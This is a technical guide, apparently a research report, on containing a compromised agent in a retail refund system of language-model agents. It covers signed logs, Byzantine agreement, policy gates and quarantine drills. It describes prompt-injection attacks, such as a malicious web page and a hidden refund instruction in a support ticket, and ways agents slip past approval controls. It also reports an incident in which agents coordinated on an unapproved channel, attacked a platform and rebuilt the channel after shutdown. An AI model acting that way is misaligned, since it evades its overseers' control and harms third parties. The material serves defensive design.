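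A node that doesn't respond becomes a suspect, and it can clear itself by answering. PeerReview offers two guarantees. The first, completeness, is that a node can't break the protocol in a way that affects a correct node without consequences. Eventually, every correct node will have proof against at least one of the faulty nodes involved, or will suspect it permanently. The second, accuracy, is that no correct node ever has valid proof against another correct node or suspects one forever. The guarantees rest on six assumptions:

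- Each program is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Messages between correct nodes eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.
- Each node has one identity and one key, and nobody can forge its signature.
- Witnesses have a reference copy of each program that can start from a saved state.
- Each node and its witnesses include at least one correct node.

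In one test, three faulty nodes in a peer-to-peer email system denied that a stored object existed. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. With five witnesses for each node, the email system's network traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second per node. Haeberlen and colleagues found that PeerReview's full guarantees are practical for up to hundreds of nodes, so they would be practical for eight agents.

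### Why replay fails for language models

The first assumption is the obstacle, because a language model usually chooses each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones. Haeberlen and colleagues handled ordinary randomness by recording the random number generator's starting value, and handled clocks by recording the time of each event. Recording the starting value helps only if the witness can run the same model in exactly the same way, which the retailer can't do with a model that another company hosts. Reid and colleagues note that repeated runs of a multi-agent system from the same state can end differently. A difference on replay therefore wouldn't prove that an agent was compromised, and treating it as proof would condemn healthy agents.

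Witnesses could instead treat the model's output as a recorded input and replay only the ordinary code around it. This would show whether Reader's software sent what the model wrote and whether a gate applied its rules. But something other than Reader's software must then record the model's output, because that software could make up the record. *Hearsay*'s test environment does this with a separate ledger of everything that passes between the model and the software.

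Even perfect replay wouldn't expose a misled Reader, because an identical copy of the model given the same malicious web page would write the same false report. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge this general problem, giving the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Detecting the error requires a second source, such as another weather station nearby.

If the operator restores Supervisor together with its old log, Supervisor will reuse entry numbers for different messages, and its witnesses will have proof that it kept two histories. The log therefore has to stay outside the restored state. *VCT* describes a similar problem in conversations with language models, where users can legitimately edit an earlier prompt and start a new branch, which a simple chain can't represent.

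### Evidence that another company can check

In a dispute with Supplier's company a year later, the retailer's systems may have changed, and the company may not trust them anyway. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, propose saving a bundle of evidence for each message, which a reviewer can check without contacting either company. Each part supports a limited conclusion:

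| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | The holder of the sender's key signed the message | Whether anyone logged or received it |
| Inclusion proof and signed checkpoint | The log contains the message | Whether the recipient received it |
| Witness's signature | The witness endorsed the checkpoint | Whether the log can show others a different history |
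| Append-only proof | The later checkpoint extends the earlier one | Whether everyone has seen the same checkpoints |
| Chain of delegations | The sender had authority to act for someone else | Whether anyone completed the work |
| Recipient's signed receipt | The recipient accepted the message for processing | Whether the processing succeeded |

In ten cases during testing, the system refused a message after logging it, so an inclusion proof alone would have made the refused message look accepted.

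Alshammari and Bahsi tested the checking program on invented healthcare messages. It rejected all 17 bundles in which they had corrupted or removed one thing. But when they replaced the test result that an insurance claim relied on with another genuine result from the same case, the program accepted the bundle in all 50 trials, because both documents were valid. They then had the sender sign the hash and log position of the exact result, and the corrected program rejected all 200 bundles with wrong references. The refund cluster's messages already list the hashes of their sources, but a verifier has to compare those hashes with the documents it receives.

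The typical bundle took up 4.6 to 6.9 kilobytes, depending on the message type. Saving one for every message in the refund cluster would take several gigabytes a day, so it makes more sense to save bundles only for payments and for messages to or from Supplier.

The reviewer still has to assume that the list of public keys is genuine, that nobody stole a key, that the parties who produced the evidence didn't collude, and that the check uses the rules the companies agreed on. Under weaker rules, the program would accept a bundle with less evidence. The prototype's witness was also not independent, since it ran inside the logging process and signed checkpoints without checking whether they were consistent.

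Each company's log covers only its own systems, so Reid and colleagues recommend a shared way to identify agents, a shared tamper-evident log, and records that each participant signs for its own agents. In the refund cluster, the retailer would sign what Reader sent, and Supplier's company would sign what Supplier did with it. A signature commits a company to its account but doesn't prove that the action happened. Reid and colleagues have not built or tested such a log, so there are no measurements to compare with those for the bundles.

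They also distinguish three reasons investigators fail to identify the agent responsible. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to do harm. Better logs help with the first two. In the third case, investigators can only attribute the harm to the group.

### What to log and who may use it

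Besides messages, the refund cluster's log should give an investigator each gate's decision and the reason for it, including refusals, the result of each credential check, every quarantine order and receipt, every read and write in Records, and every tool call with its details. The details of tool calls are easy to leave out. Zhao notes that a current IETF draft on agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. Without the recipient, a "refund sent" entry would be useless for recovering £400.

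No agent should be able to write to the log directly. The gates can send entries to a logging service that can add them but has no command for changing or deleting them. Each entry should name its writer, because Reader's account of a tool call is weaker evidence than the tool's account. Ghosh's protocol separates the two kinds of account and never treats an agent's own report as proof.

Read access needs limits too, because the log collects bank details, addresses and internal decisions from every agent, far more than any single agent can see. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields and restricting access by role. Agents shouldn't read the log during normal work, since it contains the malicious text that misled Reader. If an investigator uses a language model to search the log, that model should have no tools that can change anything.

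Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for at least months, and for much longer than any expected outage. Proof of a fault remains valid after the log is gone because anyone can check its signatures, but evidence found after that may be impossible to confirm. For the refund cluster, the log should cover at least the longest time a compromise might go unnoticed, plus the time customers have to dispute a payment.

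The law may also require a log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

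### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Long retention conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. If a customer has the right to have their bank details erased, the retailer can't just remove the entry, because the chain would no longer verify. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from hashes of the contents and storing the encrypted contents separately. When the retention period ends, it clears the contents, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. The chain still verifies, and the log still shows that an event happened and what the gate decided.

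A plain hash can still reveal short or predictable contents. Anyone who suspects that an entry said "Parcel 4417 arrived damaged" can hash that sentence and compare the two hashes. Ghosh's protocol mixes a random 32-byte value into the hash of a tool call's arguments. If the retailer deletes both that value and the contents, including from every backup, nobody can test guesses any more.

Once the contents of entry 3 are deleted, investigators can use the log to prove that Reader sent something at second 10, but not what it sent. Where the law allows, the retailer should therefore suspend deletion for entries linked to an open incident. It should also require a second person to approve each redaction, because an attacker who can redact entries can hide evidence without forging anything.

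## What containment guarantees when agents differ in trust

At second 40, Payments must decide whether to send £400 because of a claim that began with Reader, the cluster's least trusted agent. Signatures show Payments' gate who vouched for the claim, but even a perfect record of who said what doesn't settle the decision. Deciding how much to trust signed claims when some signers are dishonest is an old problem in computer science.

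### Agreement with and without signatures

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine an army camped around an enemy city. A commander sends the other generals, the lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals may be traitors, possibly including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
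2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

Suppose first that the generals can't sign messages. Every message arrives and the recipient knows who sent it, but a general can lie about what another general said. With three generals, a single traitor makes the problem unsolvable. For example, the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, condition 2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore order one loyal lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, and both will obey, which violates condition 1.

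Lamport and colleagues prove that, without signatures, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Eight agents could therefore cope with two traitors but not three, which would take ten agents.

Signatures remove this limit, provided that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and anyone can verify one. Each lieutenant signs the order it received and passes it on to the others. If the commander signed "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for another, each ends up with both signed orders. They then know the commander is a traitor and follow a default they agreed on beforehand. This works for any number of traitors, though it can take up to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *m* − 1) messages among *n* generals to cope with *m* traitors. For eight agents, that is up to 210 messages with two traitors and 5,040 with six. The method also requires messages between loyal generals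 to arrive within a known time.

In the refund cluster, signatures prevent Reader from misreporting what Supervisor asked for, because Reader can't put Supervisor's signature on a different request. Reader can still lie in its own name. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can sign two conflicting statements with its own key. If Reader did this, its peers would have proof against it once they compared messages. But Reader can avoid leaving that proof by sending all seven peers the same false report, such as that parcel 4417 arrived damaged. They would then all hold the same signed report, as the theory requires.

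Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that if a radar station sends meaningless data, their method can only ensure that every processor uses the same meaningless data. For important inputs, they recommend several separate input devices.

Language-model agents also fit the theory imperfectly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the classical results assume deterministic behaviour and a fixed, known number of faulty members. A language model's answers vary, and a compromise can spread while the agents are still deciding. Two healthy copies of Reviewer might judge the same claim differently, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either was compromised. The survey concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of such agents. That conclusion is fair for the models' judgements but too broad for the receiving gates, which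 are ordinary deterministic code. The gates could use signed messages to agree on which quarantine order the operator sent, whatever the models behind them do.

### How Reader's claim gains authority

Reader's false report passes through two honest agents before it reaches Payments. The trust levels of Reviewer and Supervisor below are illustrative.

| Second | Signed statement | Signer's trust level | What the signer knows about the damage |
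|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reader: "Parcel 4417 arrived damaged" | Low | What a web page said |
| 20 | Reviewer: "The damage claim meets the policy" | Medium | What Reader said |
| 40 | Supervisor: "Refund £400 for 4417" | High | What Reviewer said |

The signer's trust level rises at each step, but the only evidence of damage is still one web page. Reviewer is qualified to apply the refund policy, but its statement also relies on Reader's claim about the parcel, which Reviewer has never seen. If Payments' gate gives each message the trust level of its signer, the false claim goes from low to high trust in 30 seconds, without the attacker having to forge a signature or steal a key.

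Reviewer could avoid vouching for Reader's claim by signing only the part it can judge: "If parcel 4417 arrived damaged, the policy allows a refund." The claim that the parcel did arrive damaged would be sent separately, in Reader's original signed message. Payments' gate could then require evidence for each part, and the only evidence of damage would be Reader's message. A conclusion should be trusted no more than the least trusted source it depends on.

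Another signature helps only if the signer has its own way to check the claim. Suppose Reviewer examines the customer's photograph and Supplier opens the returned parcel, and each misses 10 per cent of false damage claims. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of false claims get past both. But if both rely on Reader's report, they approve every false claim Reader makes.

A larger group of agents can also sign a false claim. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* explains that if at most *f* agents are compromised, any 2*f* + 1 signatures from different agents include at least *f* + 1 from honest ones. With one compromised agent, for example, at least two of any three signatures are from honest agents. But honest agents can still be wrong, and they can all be wrong together if the compromised agent is their only source of information.

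### A policy check after a compromised reviewer

If a reviewer can be wrong or compromised, its approval shouldn't be enough to trigger an action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when ordinary code checks the action again. The test used a chain of four agents: a supervisor, a researcher that retrieves documents, a validator that approves or rejects each task, and an executor that changes a database of 1,000 email records. The executor could require a signed, single-use token for the particular task, and could separately check the action against a policy. The chain ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times each.

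The main attack replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything without consulting the model, so its review failed by design. The attacker also held the secret for signing tokens. All the unsafe tasks ran without the executor's two checks. Adding both checks stopped every unsafe task and still let all the safe ones run.

The researchers also tested each check separately against the same attacker, in a single run:

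| Checks before execution | Unsafe tasks that ran |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token gave no protection because an attacker with the secret can sign a valid one for any task. It might stop an attacker without the secret, but Safin and colleagues didn't test that. The policy check held because it used only the proposed action and the records that action would affect. It didn't use the validator's reasons or the retrieved documents, so the attacker's text couldn't influence it.

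The researchers derived the first version of the policy from the same labels they used to score the tasks, which made a perfect result almost certain. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions, and again no unsafe task ran. However, the same team wrote the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that a correct policy contains a compromised reviewer, but it does not show how hard such a policy is to write.

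A second attack left the validator in place and had the researcher agent retrieve a document containing a fake approval. The validator, which ran on the open model Gemma 4, approved no unsafe tasks, even without the executor's checks. But the fake approval also led it to block 49.1 per cent of the safe tasks. Adding a model call that removed such claims before the validator saw them reduced this to 7.4 per cent. The validator then approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks stopped them. The fake approvals were conspicuous, so subtler ones might be harder to remove.

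In the refund cluster, a list of permitted actions would prevent Reader's report from leading to something unrelated, such as deleting customer records. It wouldn't prevent the £400 refund, because Payments' job is to refund damaged parcels. To prevent that refund, the policy also has to specify what evidence of damage is needed.

### How many signers a false claim needs

One way to specify the evidence is to list which combinations of signers are sufficient. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measure how hard such a rule is to defeat. Let 𝒬(x) be the collection of signer sets that can authorise an action x. The *authority cut* is the size of the smallest one,

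κ(x) = min |Q| over all Q in 𝒬(x).

It is one if a single signer is enough and two if any two of three designated signers are needed. An attacker who controls fewer signers than the authority cut can't produce a valid authorisation for a false claim. This depends on several assumptions:

- Different parties control the signing keys, and nobody can forge a signature.
- Honest signers don't sign false claims without support.
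- The gate that checks the signatures is sound, and every protected action goes through it.

The second assumption fails in the refund cluster. Suppose Payments requires signatures from both Reviewer and Supervisor, so the authority cut is two. The attacker controls only Reader, which has no signing authority, but Reviewer and Supervisor both rely on Reader's account of the damage, so they sign and Payments sends the £400. The two-signer rule works only if at least one signer checks the damage without relying on Reader. The first assumption can also fail, for example if both signers' keys are in one signing service that the attacker has compromised.

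Zhu and colleagues also gave each of four models 240 cases in which a claim was false and its proof of authorisation was defective. Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 54.2 per cent of cases, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1 per cent, GPT-5.4 in 0.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The gate carried out none of these requests.

The gate has a perfect record because it is ordinary code that refuses invalid proofs. The executed actions therefore reveal little about the models. A retailer that counted only completed payments could not distinguish a model that never tries to make an unauthorised payment from one that tries half the time. A sudden increase in refused requests could be an early sign that something has misled an agent. After each refusal, the researchers also told the models the true state of affairs, and the models chose a safe next step in all 257 replies.

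The gate still accepts a false claim if its proof is valid. In a separate test with Llama, no false claim led to an action while the attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut, but every false claim led to one once the attacker controlled enough signers. Two other models failed preset behavioural checks and took no part, so the test confirms how the gate works but is weak evidence about models in general.

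The team also tested whether knowing that a claim comes from a verified sender helps a model. They made pairs of cases in which the model saw the same message, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. The table shows how often each model chose to act.

| Model | Unsigned, true | Unsigned, false | Verified sender, true | Verified sender, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
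| Nemotron 3 Super | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The messages carrying true and false claims were identical, so no model could have told them apart. The test measures how the sender's identity changes how likely a model is to act, and the effect was unpredictable. Identity made no difference to Claude and almost none to Llama, but it stopped Nemotron from acting at all. Nemotron was also sensitive to irrelevant details, since it acted in 83.3 per cent of both true and false cases when the message included metadata that conferred no authority. In an earlier experiment, a verified identity combined with delegated authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on false claims, with a similar increase for true claims.

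These results suggest having the gate check the sender's credentials without showing them to the model. If a signature makes the model more willing to act on a message regardless of its content, it helps an attacker who controls a properly signed agent.

A message's route seems to matter less than how its wording changes along the way. When Zhu and colleagues kept the final message the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large, statistically clear difference. When they let intermediate agents rewrite the message, the rate of wrongly executed actions differed between two routes by up to 40 points for GPT-5.4, though much less for some other models. That second test changed the route and the wording together, so it can't separate their effects.

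### Messages that carry evidence

Instead of collecting more signatures, a recipient could ask for evidence that the sender couldn't have made up. Ghosh's protocol PCM, short for Proof-Carrying Messages, works like this:

1. Each tool call by an agent goes to a signing service that the agent can't control. The service records the call in a log that the agent can't write to.
2. A separate program, the executor, runs important calls and reports the results to the service. If the agent runs a call itself, the service marks the result as the agent's own report, which never counts as proof.
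3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support each claim, with hash-tree proofs that the records are in the log.
4. The recipient checks the records without having to contact anyone and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

The protocol covers only four kinds of claim: that a test suite passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a web host, and that it wrote a particular file.

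Approvals are hard to prove because agents choose the names of their own calls. An agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then cite that approval in support of a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records: the person's answer, the request it answered, and the call that the request was about. The recipient can also require the approval to cover the present request. Ghosh added this option after an early version accepted a $5 approval as support for a $50 request.

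For the main test, Ghosh produced 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 were lies, such as invented events, edited records, replayed messages and expired permissions. The comparison included models of several existing protocols:

| What the recipient checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| The signature on the sender's Agent Card | 712 |
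| HTTP Message Signatures, with replay checks | 682 |
| Receipts showing that the cited records are in a log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed payment authorisations (AP2) | 504 |
| HTTP signatures, SCITT and AP2 together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

Authenticating the sender caught few lies, because a lying agent can sign its lies with its own key. Log receipts caught forged records but not real records that didn't support the claim. Payment authorisations caught most lies about permission and none about tests, websites or files. Ghosh modelled the protocols from their specifications and didn't run the actual software.

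PCM rejected 626 of the lies and marked another 76 as unproven. The ten lies it accepted all cited evidence that was genuine but out of date. Five cited a passing test run from before a code change that made the tests fail. The other five cited the first version of a file that the agent had since overwritten. In the refund cluster, Supplier could write a file listing a parcel as returned, correct it a minute later, and still prove that it had written the first version. The sender chooses which records to include, so it cannot prove that nothing has changed since.

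A recipient can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence, and if it has the file, it can compare the contents. Ghosh has also designed, but not yet tested, a stronger solution in which the sender would have to include every record from the claimed event to the present, linked by hashes so that it couldn't leave one out. This would add about a kilobyte for each later record.

PCM accepted 10 of 712 lies, but would probably do worse against new attacks. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, and fixed several faults after a first run in which PCM accepted 23 of 687. PCM also missed two of its four targets, because it accepted some lies when the target was none, and proved 76 of 78 honest claims when the target was at least 99 per cent. In the two claims it failed to prove, the agent had reached a website that returned "page not found", and the log recorded the request as a failure.

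PCM would help only partly against Reader. It would prevent Reader from inventing a manager's approval or a visit to the courier's site. But if a web page misled Reader by reporting that the parcel was damaged, Reader could prove that it visited the page, but PCM couldn't prove the damage. PCM would also keep Reviewer's restatement from looking better supported than it is. Evidence has to come from the sender's own work, so Reviewer can't present Reader's records as its own, and Payments would receive the damage report as Reviewer's unsupported claim.

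PCM also cannot revoke a permission that one agent has already passed to another. Such permissions last up to 24 hours, so the retailer would need to separately block any that passed through Reader.

### Guarantees by kind of compromise

The table extends the three kinds of compromise to cases where the attacker controls several agents or a gate. It assumes that the retailer has put in place all the measures described so far.

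| What the attacker controls | What containment guarantees | Assumptions | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's model | Reader can't sign as another agent or trigger anything beyond its limits | Reader's software is sound, gates trace each claim to its source, and every protected action passes through a gate | Make false claims within those limits until quarantine |
| Reader's process or key | A gate that has blocked the key refuses everything signed with it | The block reaches the gate, or the gate requires recent proof of Reader's status | Send anything as Reader during the exposure window |
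| Fewer signers than the authority cut | The attacker can't authorise a false claim alone | The keys are separate, and honest signers check the facts independently | Mislead honest signers into supplying the missing signatures |
| Enough signers to reach the authority cut | The loss stays below a fixed cap, and the log shows who signed | Those signers can't change the cap or the log | Authorise any false claim within the cap |
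| The credential issuer or signing service | Nothing that depends on its signatures, but nobody can secretly rewrite older log entries | Outside parties hold checkpoints of the log | Create new agents, permissions and signatures |
| Payments' gate | The loss stays below the bank's own limit | The bank enforces its limit without relying on the gate | Send money up to that limit |

A retailer can check some of the assumptions directly, such as that two signers use different keys or that Payments can reach the bank only through its gate. Confirming that honest signers judge the facts independently is much harder, because two agents with separate keys may still use the same model and read the same entries in Records.

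### Channels outside the gates

Signatures and quarantine affect only messages that pass through a receiving gate, not what two agents exchange through other channels. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined a July incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had approved.

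In the refund cluster, any place where one agent can write and another can read could serve as such a channel, including the notes field of a customer's claim or a comment on a public website. A quarantined Reader that still has access to any of these places can keep influencing its peers. Its messages there are unsigned, and the gates' logs don't record them. The operator therefore has to cut Reader's network and file access as well as block its credential. Before any incident, the retailer should list every place where the agents can read and write, and restrict each agent to the ones it needs.

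The retailer will probably miss some channels, but a check on actions still works if it does. Suppose Supervisor reads Reader's claim in a notes field and orders a refund. Payments' gate requires evidence of damage and finds none, so it blocks the refund regardless of how the claim reached Supervisor. The check fails only if an agent can move money without passing through the gate.

### Identity controls or limits on actions

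Most of the effort should arguably go into limiting the actions that any agent's messages can trigger. These limits apply from second 0, before anyone suspects Reader, whereas identity controls stop a misled agent only after someone decides to revoke it. The limits also work whether the cause is an attack, a stolen key or an honest mistake. In Safin and colleagues' test, the policy check still worked when the attacker could sign valid tokens.

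Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever exceed its permissions. An agent could run another program and delete important files only if that program finishes. A method that could always tell whether such agents are safe could also tell whether any given program finishes, and computer scientists have long known that no general method can do that. The proof rules out certifying every agent in advance, but not a gate that refuses each deletion when the agent requests it.

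Limits alone can also allow large thefts, because they cap only how fast money can leave. The total loss also depends on how long detection and quarantine take. Suppose the gate allows up to ten refunds an hour, of up to £50 each, on evidence that comes only from Reader. In the minute before quarantine, Reader could cause a loss of at most £500. Without the limits, the loss could be £48,000 if each of its 120 messages led to a £400 refund. If the compromise went unnoticed for three weeks and nobody quarantined Reader, the loss could reach £252,000 even with the limits.

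The gate also needs identity controls to apply this limit, because it has to identify which claims come from Reader. Without signatures, the retailer would have to give every agent the same limit. That limit would be either too strict for Supplier, which can inspect parcels, or too generous for Reader. Identity controls also let the operator remove one agent without stopping the other seven, and find out afterwards which refunds to examine.

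Stricter rules can also block legitimate work. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, which used a two-of-three signing rule, Claude acted in only 0.8 per cent of cases where action was justified. This low rate reflects the model's own caution as well as the rule, but a cluster that refuses nearly every valid refund would be of little use.

Shi and colleagues propose adjusting the requirement to the risk. An action goes ahead automatically if

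(trust in the information × trust in the plan) ÷ risk of the action

is above a high threshold. In a middle range the system asks a person, and below that it refuses. Suppose trust in Reader's report is 0.2, trust in Supervisor's plan is 0.9, and the risk of a £400 refund is 0.5. The result is 0.36, so the gate would refuse the refund if its lower threshold were 1. Looking up the case file, with a risk of 0.05, would score 3.6. The formula correctly lets poor information hold back a trusted agent, but these numbers are invented, and a real system would need a reliable way to set them. If a language model estimated the trust scores, an attacker could try to mislead that model too.

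Fixed rules are cruder but easier to check. The retailer should first cap total refunds at Payments' gate, because a cap works without knowing who is honest. It should then add individual keys and signatures, so that the gate can set a lower cap for claims that depend on Reader alone. For larger amounts, the gate could require Supplier's inspection or a person's approval. That person should see the courier's page and the customer's photograph, because someone who reads only Reviewer's summary is also relying on Reader.

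## Testing the containment before relying on it

Requiring a person's approval protects a large refund only if the software waits for the answer before sending the money. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested whether the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks do what their names suggest.

### Stop controls that don't stop

Each test was a tiny program without a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. The program wrote a line to a log at the point where a real tool's action would become irreversible. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure.

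| Control | What an operator would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | While a person decides, no other action in the same step takes effect | The other action took effect in all five frameworks that ask for approval beforehand |
| Cancellation | Nothing takes effect after the caller sees the cancellation | An action did in all six, depending on how the tool ran |
| Time limit | Nothing takes effect after the timeout | An action did in three, and a fourth reported the timeout only once the action had taken effect |
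| Resuming after approval | The framework doesn't repeat finished actions | The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated them |

Khan then ran four language models in LangGraph on three tasks, each with a sensitive action such as a transfer. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action took effect while the approval was still pending. This happened in 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek. The action went ahead every time a model requested it in the same turn as another call. When Khan sent every action through a gate outside the framework, none of the 1,200 runs failed this way. Khan wrote that gate, and it works only if no action can bypass it.

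The three tasks tend to provoke the failure. On an independent benchmark, the models mostly made changes one at a time, so the failure may be rare in ordinary work. But an attacker can make it common. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o produced the dangerous combination in 95 of 100 runs, though Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Months of normal operation therefore wouldn't show that an approval step holds under attack.

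The order of the steps matters too. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 actions that ran alongside the approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 363 placed after it did. The retailer should make the payment depend on the approval, and have Payments' gate check that the approval exists.

### A drill on the refund cluster

The retailer can run a drill on a copy of the cluster, using claims for parcels that don't exist and sending the refunds to its own bank account. A test program takes Reader's place and, every second, sends one report to Reviewer and one to Records, both signed with Reader's key. Each report carries a unique code, such as drill-0042, and an odd but harmless detail, such as blue tape on the parcel's left corner. The code identifies the message, and the detail is included because a model that summarises the report may drop the code but keep the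 detail.

1. **Run it without a quarantine.** Marked refunds should reach the test account and marked entries should reach Records. If they don't, a clean result later on proves nothing, as in Ghifiardi's run where every export request went to an address that didn't exist.
2. **Order the quarantine at second 60** on a fresh copy, through the service that the operator would use in an emergency.
3. **Keep sending until second 660,** even after Reader's own process stops, as a thief with the key would. Ten minutes is twice the lifetime of a five-minute credential.
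4. **Count the effects.** Look for marked refunds in the bank's records, and for marked files and memory entries. Then compare them with the gates' logs. A refund that no gate accepted means that there is a way around the gates.
5. **Clean up and look again.** Search for the codes, and ask the Workers ordinary questions about the test parcels to see whether the blue tape comes back.

The other agents should handle ordinary test claims throughout, so that the drill also shows how much healthy work the quarantine disrupts.

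A drill that deliberately cuts a connection should cut only that one, because in a general outage calls fail even if no gateway enforces anything. Liu and colleagues did this in their revocation experiment, and also kept all their machines' clocks within 10 milliseconds of each other.

The basic drill covers only a straightforward quarantine. These cases test the ways it can go wrong:

| Case | Expected result | Sign of failure |
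|---|---|---|
| **Replayed message:** resend an old report, then restart Reviewer and send it again | Reviewer's gate refuses both copies | The same one-time value appears twice among accepted messages |
| **Stolen key:** sign messages as Reader from another machine | Every gate refuses them once it has the order | The messages stop only when someone disconnects that machine |
| **Unreachable issuer:** cut its connection at second 55 | Payments' gate refuses orders it can't check, and Reviewer's gate marks unchecked reports | A refund goes out, or an unchecked report has no mark |
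| **One gate misses the news:** block the order's route to Records' gate | The operator sees that Records hasn't confirmed, and its gate refuses Reader once its revocation data is too old | The operator sees "complete" while marked entries keep appearing |
| **Relay by a healthy peer:** have Reviewer forward a marked report at second 70 | Payments' gate refuses it and Reviewer keeps its access | Payments sends the refund, or the system quarantines Reviewer |
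| **Restored old copy:** start Reader from a copy saved before second 0, under a new name | The gates refuse it until it gets a new grant | The copy works at once with the old permissions |
| **False accusation:** have a Worker accuse Payments without evidence | The operator gets a report to investigate | Payments loses its access |
| **Lagging clock:** set Reviewer's gate back 30 seconds | The gate detects the error and refuses messages until someone corrects the clock | It accepts Reader for longer than the design allows |

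In the six-stage completion test, a missed order means that a server has stored the revocation but a gate hasn't enforced it. Testing a lagging clock requires a separate, accurate clock, because a gate whose clock is 30 seconds slow would record an acceptance at second 130 as second 100.

Khan's results suggest a ninth case, in which the operator cancels a slow bank call that Payments has already started. The system should either stop the payment or report that it may have gone through. The test fails if the operator sees "cancelled" and the money arrives anyway.

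### Standing down a whole team

These cases quarantine one agent at a time. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed in November 2026 that organisations also run stand-down drills on whole teams of agents. Such a drill checks that agents ordered to stop can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. Under the proposal, agents get no system access until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop.

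The article's example is the July incident with the unapproved message board. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) adds that an earlier attempt to end the activity by halting the experiments and wiping the shared storage had failed, because newly started agents built another board within two days.

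A team drill should therefore continue after the restart. The retailer could stop all seven of its agents, check that no scheduled job or token still works, restart the agents and spend several days searching for the blue tape. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* also proposes that operators show they can continue essential work without the AI. For the retailer, that might mean processing urgent refunds by hand.

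Agents that restart also need an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a checklist for the software that runs an agent's tools, requires that a stop withdraw every open approval request. It describes a fault in which the model then receives the message "denied, do not retry". In the refund cluster, Supervisor could later reject a legitimate refund on the mistaken basis that a person had already refused it.

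### Adding up the results for two designs

Suppose the retailer is choosing between two designs. With *sender block*, each gate fetches a list of blocked agents every 30 seconds, and the cleanup deletes only what Reader signed. With *block and trace*, the operator pushes the order to the gates, and the cleanup also withdraws everything derived from Reader's messages and restarts Reviewer. The table gives invented results and unit costs for one drill.

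| Measure | Sender block | Block and trace | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages accepted before the decision | 120 | 120 | £4 |
| Messages accepted after it | 10 + 30 = 40 | 2 + 5 = 7 | £4 |
| Time from the decision to the last acceptance | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | – |
| Healthy agents wrongly cut off | None | Reviewer, for 3 minutes | £10 per minute |
| Work lost (healthy claims to redo) | 0 | 20 | £5 |
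| Contaminated entries still retrievable | 7 | 1 | £40 |
| **Total cost** | **£920** | **£678** | |

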